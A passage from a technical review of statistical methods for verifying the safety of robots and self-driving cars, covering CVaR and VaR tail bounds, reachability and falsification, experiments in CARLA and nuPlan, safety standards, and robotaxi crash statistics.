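More runs make the tester less likely to miss this particular outcome, but no number of runs bounds the worst case in general. Suppose a million runs of robot B show no cost above 0.3, and the tester concludes that 0.3 is its worst case. Another robot behaves like B except that it touches someone in one run out of 100 million. There is a 99% chance that a million runs of this robot would also show no contact, and the tester would then conclude that its worst case is 0.3 when it is actually 1.

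The same argument rules out any other method, just as it rules out a bound on the CVaR of a cost that has no known limit. A method that works for every system must return M, which the tester knew before the first run, in at least a fraction 1 − δ of tests.

CVaR does not have this problem when M is known. Adding the one-in-100-million contact raises the worst case from 0.3 to 1, but raises CVaR at α = 0.05 by less than a millionth. Faults too rare to appear in the test hardly affect CVaR, so a finite number of runs can bound it. This seems to me both the real reason for using CVaR in place of the worst case and the main weakness of doing so, since CVaR is measurable because it gives little weight to what the test is likely to miss.

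In the Robotarium test, Akella and colleagues drew start positions and goals uniformly, so their 2.75% limit on the share of runs that fail also applies to the share of the space of conditions that fails, provided that the conditions alone decide the outcome. If noise also affects the outcome, each condition counts in proportion to how often it fails, so the limit allows 5.5% of conditions to fail half the time.

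A share of 2.75% can be a large region. Each of the three robots has a start position, a heading and a goal, which take five numbers per robot, or 15 in total. If the space were a 15-dimensional box, a smaller box spanning 79% of the range of every number would fill only 2.75% of it. With six robots and 30 numbers, the smaller box would span 89% of each range. Adding robots does not increase the number of runs needed, but it makes the limit on the failing share less informative about where failures can occur.

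### When someone chooses the conditions

A bound on random conditions assumes that nobody is looking for the bad ones. Suppose robot A touches people only when they step out from behind a parked van, which happens in 1% of runs. A teenager who discovers this can cause contact every time. The CVaR of 0.48 covers an adversary who makes contact 20 times as likely, but this teenager makes it 100 times as likely. Protecting against an opponent who knows the system well requires a bound on the worst case over the conditions that the opponent can create.

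Akella and colleagues note in their survey that the statistical framework can include an adversary if the tester replaces the random disturbance with the one the adversary would choose in each situation. This is formally correct, but the tester must know the adversary's strategy in advance, and the result holds only for that strategy, so a cleverer adversary requires a new test.

### What the alternatives need

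Three other approaches address the worst case more directly, each with information that a test of random runs does not require.

| Approach | What the tester must supply | What a success establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Tail bound | Independent runs from the operating distribution, and M for CVaR | A limit on tail risk under that distribution, at confidence 1 − δ |
| Reachability analysis | The system's equations and a limit on every disturbance | No violation under any disturbance within the limit |
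| Lipschitz argument | Runs spread over the conditions, and a limit on how fast cost changes | A limit on the worst case over those conditions |
| Falsification | A simulator that the tester can steer | One specific failure |

Reachability analysis uses the system's equations to compute, at each step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. If this set never touches an obstacle, no disturbance within the assumed limit can cause a collision, whether the disturbance arises by chance or an opponent chooses it. The computed set is usually larger than the set of states the system can actually reach, so the analysis can fail to show that a safe system is safe.

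*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* applies part of this idea to a wheeled robot navigating among eight obstacles. For each state the robot visits, a program computes bounds on the speeds and turning rates that the neural network could output if every sensor input were off by up to 0.01. The researchers then simulate the nine combinations of lowest, middle and highest speed and turning rate over one control interval, and judge the state safe if none leads to a collision. The guarantee covers only the bounds on the network's outputs. The researchers say that the collision check is a sampled test and does not prove the robot safe as it drives.

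They compared their method, VIA, which limits CVaR during training, with six others. These four show the pattern:

| Method | Limit during training | Runs with a collision | Average cost | States judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 15.0% | Not given | 98.4% |
| RCPO | Average cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | CVaR | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

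The researchers emphasise that RCPO had the lowest average cost but VIA had more states judged safe, so cost alone can miss a weakness that verification finds. Conversely, TD3 collided almost four times as often as RCPO in the table, yet more of its states passed the check. Training with a CVaR limit did not reliably help either. Of the seven methods, CVaR-CPO had the smallest share of states judged safe, and only SAC-Lagrangian, which limits average cost and is not in the table, collided more often. The study does not report the CVaR of the finished controllers, so we cannot tell whether ranking them by tail risk would have matched the ranking by verification.

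On a physical robot, VIA's collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, while the share of states judged safe barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. The check covers small sensor errors over a single control interval, and the extra collisions apparently came from something it doesn't cover. Verification is also slow, at about 2.5 seconds per state on ten processor threads. It required a small network with hidden layers of 26 units, whereas a bound from random runs would work the same way for a network of any size.

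A Lipschitz argument needs less knowledge of the system. Suppose d conditions, each scaled from 0 to 1, fully determine the cost of a run. Suppose also that changing each condition by at most r changes the cost by at most Lr, where L is a known number, the Lipschitz constant. After 59 runs under uniformly drawn conditions, at most 5% of conditions cost more than the highest observed cost m, with 95% confidence. If some condition had a cost of m + Lr, every condition within a distance r of it would cost more than m. These conditions fill at least a share r^d of the space, even if the bad condition lies in a corner. So r^d is at most 0.05, and the worst case is at most

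m + L × 0.05^(1/d)

With L = 1, the added margin is 0.05 for one condition, 0.22 for two and 0.82 for fifteen. The argument turns a limit on the share of bad conditions into a limit on the worst case, but the worst-case limit is almost useless when there are many conditions. The tester must also know L beforehand, because a narrow spike in cost can fall between any finite set of runs. For robots, a useful L may not exist, because the cost can jump between two nearly identical starting points. For example, a robot that passes a pedestrian on the left from one starting point may pass on the right from a point a millimetre away.

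Falsification searches for a failure instead of establishing a guarantee. Akella and colleagues describe the usual approach as minimising the robustness score over a set of conditions, for example by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to choose the next condition to try. The search can find a failure in far fewer runs than random testing if the score falls gradually as conditions approach it. Without that gradual fall, the search may do no better than chance.

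A failure found this way shows that the system can fail, and engineers can replay it and repair the cause. An unsuccessful search establishes very little, because its runs do not come from the operating distribution and cannot be used in any of the bounds on VaR or CVaR. A sensible order is to search first, repair any failures found, and then bound the tail of the repaired system with fresh random runs.

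### Every distribution with the same mean and covariance

The method in Kishida (2025), *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, falls between assuming a known distribution and assuming a pure worst case. The tester supplies only the mean and covariance of a network's inputs, and the method bounds the highest CVaR that any distribution with that mean and covariance could produce.

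For a single cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the dual representation gives this worst CVaR directly. The adversary's average is μ plus the covariance of w and X, which is at most μ plus σ times the standard deviation of w. Since w averages 1 and never exceeds 1/α, its variance is at most 1/α − 1. The worst CVaR is therefore

μ + σ √((1 − α)/α)

Robot A has a mean of 0.034 and a standard deviation of 0.129, so at α = 0.05 the formula gives 0.60, while the robot's true CVaR is 0.48. For robot B the formula gives 0.33, which is above B's worst case of 0.3, because the formula doesn't use any limit on the cost.

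Kishida applies this idea to a neural network. The method describes the inputs, the network's internal functions and the safety requirement by quadratic inequalities, and a solver checks whether a single matrix inequality combining them holds. If it does, the output's violation is at most the input's for every input. Because CVaR is monotone, the worst CVaR of the output's violation then cannot exceed that of the input's. This takes no more computation than an earlier method's check for bounded inputs.

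One experiment used a network with 64 inputs, 32 hidden units and ten outputs that recognises handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Kishida generated inputs from six distributions intended to match the mean and covariance of images of the digit 6, and measured how far the score for "6" exceeded the highest other score. With normal inputs, the network was always right, and the margin averaged 4.28 over the worst 20% of cases. With the heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution, it was right 94.3% of the time, and the worst 20% had an average margin of −0.092. (The printed condition for a correct classification subtracts the scores in the wrong order. Anyone repeating the experiment should reverse it.)

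The paper concludes that the method handles heavy-tailed inputs well, which is hard to reconcile with that negative margin. A guarantee for every distribution with the given mean and covariance should cover the t-distribution. The generated inputs may not have matched the covariance closely, or the certificate may not have covered this margin. In practice, the tester must also estimate the mean and covariance from data, and heavy tails make those estimates unreliable. Kishida recommends allowing for this when choosing α and checking the result against the CVaR of separate data.

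### Too cautious or not cautious enough

Worst-case analysis can rule out every design. A pedestrian can always walk into a parked robot, so if people may do anything, even a robot that is switched off has a worst-case cost of 1. The analyst therefore has to assume limits on what people can do, for instance that they walk at no more than two metres per second and do not aim for the robot. Setting these limits is much like choosing α, since both are judgements about which events to discount, but the limits exclude certain kinds of event while α gives rare events less weight.

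A planning method can also introduce excess caution. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) examines a CVaR planner that follows the adversary's changed probabilities. In one example at α = 0.1, the adversary raises the chance of a bad step from 0.1 to 1, which leaves the good step with probability zero. If the good step happens anyway, the planner assumes the adversary has unlimited power from then on and plans for the worst case. The paper shows that this caution is unnecessary, because the agent can improve its average from there without making its CVaR worse.

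Tail analysis has the opposite fault. A hypothetical robot D keeps a full metre from people in 99.9% of runs and hits someone in the other 0.1%. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.02, far below the 0.26 of robot B, which never touches anyone. With a pass mark of 0.1, D would pass and B would fail. A fleet of D robots making 20,000 deliveries a day would hit about 20 people daily.

Robot D needs a separate limit on its contact rate, with as many runs as that limit requires. Where the physics is simple, as with braking distance on a dry surface, a worst-case proof is often practical and leaves less to estimate statistically. Pedestrian behaviour and camera errors seldom have defensible limits, so a tail bound may be the best evidence available for them.

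### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, deals with harm from a system that works as designed but is inadequate for the situation, such as a camera system that does not recognise an overturned lorry. It distinguishes known from unknown scenarios and hazardous from harmless ones. Manufacturers must reduce the risk from known hazards and give evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. They set and justify their own numerical criteria.

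A tail bound partly fits the second task. Random runs can contain combinations of events that nobody thought of, and the bound covers the risk from them. But it does not cover hazards that the simulator cannot produce.

UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a pass mark for driving performance. A developer could use a tail bound as evidence, but would also have to justify the choice of operating distribution, cost scale and α.

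The United Nations' rules for automated driving take a similar approach. A UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted them in June 2026 as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and road trials to show that a system poses no unreasonable risk, and must keep monitoring it after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted that the draft set no single performance threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, Japan's representative said at a March 2026 meeting that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

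Two of the UN requirements support the assumptions behind a tail bound. Test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria, which are relevant to whether simulated runs resemble real ones. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the system also must not rely on learning that changes it while it drives. A bound applies to the system that was tested, so it would not cover a car that rewrote its own controller on the road.

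The rules also require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A bound on the system's CVaR alone cannot show this. The manufacturer would also need a lower bound on the CVaR of such a driver, under the same conditions and on the same cost scale, and would have to show that the system's upper bound lies below it. A comparison of this kind took about 32,000 runs each for robots A and B, even though their CVaRs differ by almost a factor of two.

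## What have risk-verification experiments on vehicles and robots found?

In driving simulators, the controller with the best average score is sometimes not the one with the lowest tail risk. Replacing a simple simulator with a more realistic one can also change how controllers rank, and even whether they pass. Most of these experiments follow *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, which proposed measuring the tail risk of the robustness score in 2021. Two studies from 2022 applied the idea to neural-network controllers for vehicles. Later work has produced tighter bounds, and certificates that a car could compute while it drives.

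### Why measure the margin as well as the violations?

A system that only just meets its requirement has little protection against modelling errors, disturbances or changed conditions, which often cause failures. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* therefore measures the risk of too little robustness instead of only the probability of a violation.

Its example is a delivery robot with six possible paths. The robot must visit two regions in order and stay out of two others. When the robot knows exactly where all the regions are, path 1 cuts through a forbidden region, path 2 clears it by 0.01, and paths 3 to 6 each have a score of 0.25. A yes-or-no check accepts paths 2 to 6 alike.

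The researchers then randomized the positions of the forbidden regions and simulated each path 15,000 times. The table gives upper bounds at δ = 0.01, and a negative number means the robot keeps a margin.

| Path | Average | VaR, α = 0.1 | VaR, α = 0.05 | VaR, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.261 | 0.335 | 0.424 |
| 3 | −0.194 | −0.075 | 0.001 | 0.086 |
| 4 | −0.233 | −0.250 | −0.177 | −0.086 |
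| 6 | −0.240 | −0.249 | −0.249 | −0.249 |

Path 2 now fails at every level. Paths 4 and 6 look the same at α = 0.1, and their averages differ by only 0.007. At α = 0.025, path 6 still has its full margin and path 4 has about a third of it.

### Four lane-keeping controllers in CARLA

The main experiment in the same paper tests four neural networks that steer a car through a double left turn at 20 kilometres per hour in CARLA, a driving simulator. Two learned to imitate CARLA's own conventional controller. The other two learned a control barrier function, which defines a set of safe states and restricts the steering to keep the car within it. One controller of each type received the car's full state. The other imitation controller received only part of the state, and the other barrier controller had to estimate the car's position in the lane from a dashboard camera.

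The researchers ran each controller 1,000 times. Each run started up to one metre from the intended path and up to 0.4 radians (23 degrees) off its direction, with random noise in the steering. The basic requirement was to stay within 2.25 metres of the path throughout, so each run's score was its largest distance from the path minus 2.25, capped at 1.25.

The controllers with partial information met this requirement in only 0.5% and 36.4% of runs. The table shows how the two controllers with full information did on all five of the study's requirements. Each cell gives the imitation controller's result, then the barrier controller's. The averages and VaRs are upper bounds at δ = 0.01, and lower is better.

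| Requirement | Average | VaR, α = 0.15 | VaR, α = 0.05 | Runs that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 2.25 m throughout | −0.25 / −0.38 | −0.17 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 1.13 | 97.5% / 86.3% |
| Stay within 2.25 m after 10 s | −0.25 / −0.81 | −0.17 / −0.94 | 0.46 / −0.79 | 97.5% / 100% |
| Settle within 1.25 m early on | −0.65 / −0.30 | −0.58 / −0.16 | −0.32 / 0.06 | 100% / 99.8% |
| Recover after drifting past 1.25 m | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.09 / −0.02 | 0.25 / 0.06 | 70.3% / 97.4% |
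| Turn back towards the path after drifting | −0.52 / −0.55 | −0.58 / −0.47 | −0.13 / −0.32 | 100% / 100% |

On the basic requirement, the barrier controller does better on average, but the imitation controller does better on VaR. The researchers chose the imitation controller because the barrier controller has a long tail of bad runs. The second row of the table shows when the violations happened. The barrier controller never broke the 2.25-metre limit after ten seconds, so all its violations happened while it was recovering from a poor start. The imitation controller failed each version of the requirement in 2.5% of runs, so every failed run was outside the limit at some point after ten seconds.

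The published lower bounds strengthen the case for the tail ranking. The average cost lies between −0.61 and −0.25 for the imitation controller and between −0.74 and −0.38 for the barrier controller. These ranges overlap, so 1,000 runs do not establish which average is lower. The VaR ranges at α = 0.15 do not overlap, running from −0.26 to −0.17 for the imitation controller and from −0.13 to 0.14 for the barrier controller.

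The case against simply counting failures is weaker. For four of the five requirements, ranking the controllers by the share of runs that met the requirement puts the same controller first as ranking them by VaR at α = 0.15. The exception is the requirement to turn back towards the path, which both controllers always met. For that requirement, the imitation controller has the better VaR at α = 0.15 and the barrier controller does at α = 0.05, so the ranking depends on α. It may also depend on units, because the score for this requirement combines a distance in metres with an angle in radians.

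The α = 0.05 column needs some caution. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.01, the printed formula adds 0.0515 to the required share of runs, raising it to 100.15%, so it gives no finite bound. A one-sided version of the same inequality would use the third-highest cost. The published figures in this column, including those that reverse the ranking on the last requirement, therefore probably depend on the worst few of the 1,000 runs.

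The binomial rule for VaR would use the 35th-highest cost instead. Only 25 of the imitation controller's runs broke the basic requirement, so its 35th-highest cost is not on the unsafe side of zero. The controller therefore passes at α = 0.05 under that rule, but fails under the published figure of 0.46.

The CVaR results have a bigger problem, because the upper bounds for all four controllers exceed the highest possible cost. They range from 1.44 to 2.78, but clipping limits every cost to at most 1.25. The researchers used Brown's bound as refined by Wang and Gao, which here adds 1.53 to the estimate. They called the bound very conservative, said it needed more data, and left CVaR out of the other four comparisons.

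The DKW bound would have been tighter on the same runs. Subtracting the margin of 1.53 gives estimated CVaRs of −0.09 for the imitation controller and 0.29 for the barrier controller. Combined with the published VaR ranges, these estimates give DKW bounds of about 0.4 and 0.7. Neither controller would pass on CVaR at α = 0.15, but both bounds would be well below the cost limit and would rank the controllers in the same order as VaR.

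### Six racing-car controllers and three sensor models

The CARLA study tested every controller in one simulator. Cleaveland and colleagues also asked whether a ranking of controllers from a simple simulator holds in a more realistic one. Their car is an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car, which drives through a right-hand turn in a hallway. A neural network steers it using 21 distance readings from a LiDAR, a laser range sensor. As before, a run's cost is positive if the car ever comes too close to the walls.

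The researchers trained six controllers by reinforcement learning and tested each with three models of the sensor. The ideal model gives the true distances with a little noise. The missing-ray model drops five of the 21 rays, chosen at random, for the whole run, which crudely imitates reflections from shiny surfaces. The learned model is a neural network trained on readings from a real car. The researchers ran each combination of controller and sensor model 50,000 times, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

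| Controller | CVaR, ideal sensor | VaR, missing rays | CVaR, missing rays | CVaR, learned sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.080 | 0.111 | 0.152 | 0.167 |
| 2 | −0.044 | 0.084 | 0.126 | 0.121 |
| 3 | −0.030 | 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.184 |
| 4 | −0.079 | 0.026 | 0.106 | 0.152 |
| 5 | −0.056 | 0.041 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| 6 | −0.044 | 0.030 | 0.078 | 0.103 |

All six controllers pass with the ideal sensor but fail with either of the other two. A tester with only the ideal simulator would have certified all six, and 50,000 runs of each would not have revealed the problem.

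The ranking of controllers also changes between the ideal sensor and the learned one. Controller 1 has the lowest CVaR with the ideal sensor but the second-highest with the learned one, and Controller 6 moves from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. In discussing these tables, Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that the racing-car results don't confirm that the controller with the lowest risk in the simple model is likely to do best in the real system. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that it is and say that their experiments confirm it.

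The missing-ray model predicts much better. Its CVaR ranking matches the learned sensor's except that controllers 2 and 4 are swapped. CVaR also predicts better than VaR. With missing rays, controller 4 has the lowest VaR but only the third-lowest CVaR, and with the learned sensor it ranks fourth on both measures.

The researchers also varied α. With missing rays, controller 4 had very good CVaRs at larger tail fractions, but other controllers overtook it as α shrank. They do not report averages. Since CVaR at α = 1 is the average, controller 4's lead at larger tail fractions suggests that the average might have favoured it too. (The printed formula for the CVaR bound uses β where it should use 1 − β. At β = 0.9 it would average over the worst 90% of runs, so anyone reusing it should make the correction.)

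The researchers checked the realism of the sensor models by comparing the steering commands each produced with those from real LiDAR readings. The learned model came closest for all six controllers. The missing-ray model gave a far better ranking than the ideal model, even though it was further from the real data for three of the six. Including the relevant kind of fault in a simulator may matter more than closely reproducing ordinary behaviour, although six controllers in one hallway are weak evidence for this.

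### An underwater vehicle in two simulators

The underwater vehicle in the same study follows a pipeline on the seabed and inspects it with sonar, which works best within a certain range of distances. The requirement, written in STL, allows the vehicle to leave that range only if it returns within a set time.

The researchers trained four controllers on a simplified model, each with a different safe range in its training reward, and labelled them 10, 15, 30 and 50. They made 5,000 runs per controller in the simplified model and 300 in a detailed physics engine. The physics engine works in real time, so 300 three-minute runs take 15 hours. As with the car, α was 0.1 and δ was 0.05.

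| Controller | VaR, simple model | VaR, physics engine | CVaR, simple model | CVaR, physics engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.1 | −7.9 | −7.0 | −4.4 |
| 15 | −1.9 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 13.1 |
| 30 | −8.3 | −6.0 | −5.3 | 8.8 |
| 50 | −10.1 | −8.4 | −7.4 | −5.5 |

This time the CVaR ranking is the same in both simulators, and the VaR ranking changes only for controllers 10 and 50, which are nearly tied in the simple model. The researchers report that when they varied α, controllers with low risk in one simulator also had low risk in the other. They do not report averages for this vehicle.

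The pass/fail verdicts are less stable than the ranking of controllers. Controller 30 passes comfortably on CVaR in the simple model but fails clearly in the physics engine. Its worst runs evidently became much worse there, while its VaR, the threshold where the tail begins, hardly changed. Because its VaR in the physics engine is still −6.0, a tester who looked only at VaR would have accepted it.

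The physics-engine figures are also less certain than they look. With 300 runs, the paper's VaR formula has a margin of 0.16, which exceeds the tail fraction of 0.1, so it cannot produce a finite bound and the published values are best read as estimates. A DKW bound on CVaR from 300 runs would give about 70% of its weight to the cost limit. If one limit applies to all the controllers, it must be at least 13.1, the CVaR of controller 15, and all four controllers would fail with this bound.

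### Tests on physical robots

Testing on physical robots is slow because even the shortest distribution-free test at α = δ = 0.05 takes 59 runs, and someone has to move the robot to a new random start before each one. The survey by Akella and colleagues includes case studies of real robots that use tail risk to plan and steer, for example underground. It describes verification as a way to find problems with a mission as well as to check that the probability statements hold.

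In these tests, a controller counts as verified if the lower bound on its robustness score is positive. This is equivalent to a negative upper bound on the VaR of its cost, so a verified controller may still fail in up to a fraction α of runs. The rule also ignores the size of the margin, so a robot with a bound of one centimetre passes just as one with a bound of half a metre does. Yet the CARLA researchers measured robustness because a robot with a small margin is much more likely to fail when conditions change.

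### Certifying one planned trajectory

A car can also use tail risk to assess a path before taking it. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) combines CVaR with split conformal prediction to do this. Chang and Ahmed tested the method on 300 sessions from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore in nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives.

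In each session, a planner proposes 15 paths for the next four seconds. The method predicts several possible futures for up to 12 nearby road users and calculates how close the car would come to them in each future. It then averages the smallest 30% or 10% of these clearances. This average is a CVaR over predicted futures, not over runs, so its accuracy depends on the predictions.

The conformal step corrects for bad predictions. On 150 of the sessions, Chang and Ahmed measured how much the predicted clearance of the selected path overstated the real one. They sorted these errors and took the 136th-smallest as the correction for a permitted error rate of 10%. Subtracting this correction from a new predicted clearance gives the certified clearance. They tested the result on the other 150 sessions.

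| Prediction used | Permitted error | Correction | Paths certified as collision-free | Bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single future | 10% | 1.43 m | 68.7% | 93.3% |
| Worst 10% of futures | 10% | 0.03 m | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| Single future | 5% | 3.66 m | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Worst 10% of futures | 5% | 0.24 m | 84.0% | 97.3% |

CVaR makes the certificate more useful, although the conformal correction is what makes it valid. A single predicted future is sometimes badly wrong, and a few large errors make the correction large for every prediction. CVaR already accounts for unfavourable futures, so it needs almost no correction. The same pattern appeared in Singapore, where several large errors raised the correction for the single prediction to 2.70 metres, while the CVaR correction was 0.02 metres.

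Chang and Ahmed did not test the plain average over the sampled futures, so part of the improvement may come from using many predictions instead of one, rather than from looking at their tail. The corrections for the worst 30% and the worst 10% were equal to two decimal places, so the choice of tail fraction seems to have made little difference.

The CVaR version certified more paths than the single prediction, but more of them were unsafe. At a permitted error of 10%, the single prediction certified 103 of the 150 test paths, and one of those came into contact with another road user's recorded position. The CVaR version certified 131, and three of those made contact. Both counts are far below the permitted 15 (10% of the 150 paths), but, as with δ, that limit does not apply to the share of certified paths that are unsafe.

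The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, as usual with split conformal prediction. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, the tester would use the ninth-largest error instead of the 15th-largest.

### How a certified path differs from a certified system

A certificate for one path covers four seconds of driving from the current situation, while a bound on the system's tail risk covers complete runs, including all replanning and all the situations that the car's earlier decisions lead to.

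Certifying each plan separately gives less confidence in a whole drive, because the chance that at least one certificate is wrong grows with the number of plans. A minute contains 15 four-second plans. If each certificate were wrong 10% of the time, independently, all 15 would hold in only about 21% of minutes. Chang and Ahmed's theory can cover many plans at once by taking the largest error in each calibration session, but their experiment assessed only one plan per session.

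Recorded traffic creates another gap because the other road users were responding to the car that was there during the recording. They do not brake or swerve in response to a new planner's path, although that path would affect their behaviour in live traffic.

Chang and Ahmed also let a simplified version of the method override the planner as it drove through 50 simulated scenarios. The method kept the planner's choice in 93.2% of 5,409 planning steps. The average minimum clearance rose from 1.223 to 1.238 metres, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the overall collision measures did not change. This version had no conformal correction, and Chang and Ahmed claim no guarantee for continuous driving.

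A car can refuse a particular path or slow down when that path fails to get a certificate. A bound on the whole system's tail risk can't guide this decision, because it is the same number for an empty street and a crowded one. An engineer could build the certificates into the controller and then use complete runs to bound the tail risk of the resulting system.

### What the experiments leave untested

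Most checks of these methods compute a bound from a small batch of runs and compare it with a much larger sample from the same simulator, as in the three-robot and MuJoCo tests of CVaR bounds. Such a check can reveal a mistake in a proof or a program, but not a difference between the simulator and the real world, because both samples share the simulator's errors. The nuPlan test has a similar limit, since its random split puts sessions from the same cities and the same data collection in both sets.

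Cleaveland and colleagues went further by changing the simulator between the two samples, and six apparently safe racing-car controllers failed. The second sample still came from a learned sensor model rather than the real car. Real data confirmed that the model produced more realistic steering on a straight section of hallway, but the study did not compare the model's predicted tail with a physical car's margins in the turn.

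A direct test need not be large. Suppose simulation gives a VaR bound at α = 0.05, and the tester then makes 100 independent runs with the physical system. If the bound holds for that system, the chance that ten or more runs exceed it is at most 3%, so ten would be good evidence against the simulator. The test would almost certainly detect a true exceedance rate of 20%, but it would detect a doubling from 5% to 10% only about 55% of the time.

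## How can failures too rare for ordinary testing be measured?

A hundred physical runs can show that a simulator is wrong about the worst 5% of outcomes, but they provide almost no information about deaths on American roads, which occur about once in 100 million vehicle miles. The amount of driving needed for a plain test is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so measuring such rare events requires either an enormous amount of driving or a way to learn more from each run.

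### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a single death to show that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. Their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate for 2013. They treated each mile as an independent run that fails with probability F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. At that rate, n miles pass without a death with probability (1 − F)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

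n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

This is the rule of three on a larger scale. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Estimating the rate takes even more driving. To estimate a rate of 1.09 to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which Kalra and Paddock put at 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

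*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that models from RAND (where Kalra and Paddock worked), Mobileye and Volvo use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial formula. For small nonzero crash counts, the Poisson distribution gives the corresponding figures.

| Deaths counted | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 | Upper limit after 271.3 million miles |
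|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 1.10 |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.75 |
| 2 | 578 million | 2.32 |
| 3 | 711 million | 2.86 |

All rates are deaths per 100 million miles, and δ is 0.05.

### What the driverless record can support

The last column uses the 271.3 million miles that Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, reports having driven without a human driver through June 2026. That is nearly the distance in the calculation, so a record with no deaths would have missed the benchmark by only about 1.3%.

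The record contains at least one death, though it is debatable whether to call it a failure. On 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo car. According to the company, the car was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle struck the motorcyclist less than a second later and drove off (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona*, 2025). Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* quotes a former Waymo adviser as saying the company was "apparently not at fault". But the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must include this one. If it is the only one, the upper limit is 1.75.

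Similar cases will keep arising as the fleet grows. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). His death came after the June cut-off, and the published mileage does not cover Dallas. If a tester decides whether such a death counts only after it happens, the test no longer has a 5% error rate.

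The 1.09 benchmark is also a poor match for a robotaxi fleet. Waymo points out that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million vehicle miles in 2022, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet that counts every crash involving one of its cars should be compared with the 3.3 figure. For the same reason, 1.09 deaths is too strict a standard for such a fleet. But the benchmark includes motorcycles, which Kalra and Paddock say have a death rate about 20 times the overall one, and this makes it too lenient for a fleet of cars.

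Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. Its evidence on "serious injury or worse" is much stronger. It reports 95% fewer such crashes than the human benchmark, or 55 fewer, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% upper limit for a count of 3 is 7.75, so the true rate is at most about 13% of the benchmark, if the benchmark is exact. Waymo leaves cases out of this count until it has a police report, and three more would raise the limit to about 20%.

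The figures on milder crashes have some independent support. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. It found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own 82%. The results for all police-reportable crashes varied between cities, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

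Even a correct average can hide a problem, because a net failure rate does not show whether risk has moved from one group of people to another. The post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, sent to a system safety mailing list by the writer of the book *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, makes this point and also warns against mismatched baselines.

All of this evidence comes from cars already carrying passengers. Before deployment, a developer has far fewer real miles and relies on simulation, where it can choose which situations to run.

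### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test than in real use, then corrects for this in the calculation. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x under the operating distribution and h(x) its probability in the test. Each run gets the weight w(x) = p(x)/h(x), so a condition that the test makes 100 times as common counts for a hundredth as much. If F is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

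q̂ = (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ) / n

The average of wF in the test is the sum of h(x) · (p(x)/h(x)) · F over all conditions. The h(x) cancels, leaving the true failure rate q. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any n, provided the test can produce every condition in which the system might fail. Its variance is

(E[wF] − q²) / n

where the expectation is over the operating distribution. The variance is small if failures carry small weights. Replacing F with the excess max(X − z, 0) gives an estimate of CVaR through the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula.

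Robot D keeps its distance in 99.9% of runs and hits someone in the other 0.1%. Suppose it has two weaknesses. In one run out of 1,000, someone steps out from behind a parked van, and in another one out of 1,000, low sun blinds the camera. Each situation leads to contact half the time, and D never touches anyone otherwise. A tester could choose among these three schemes:

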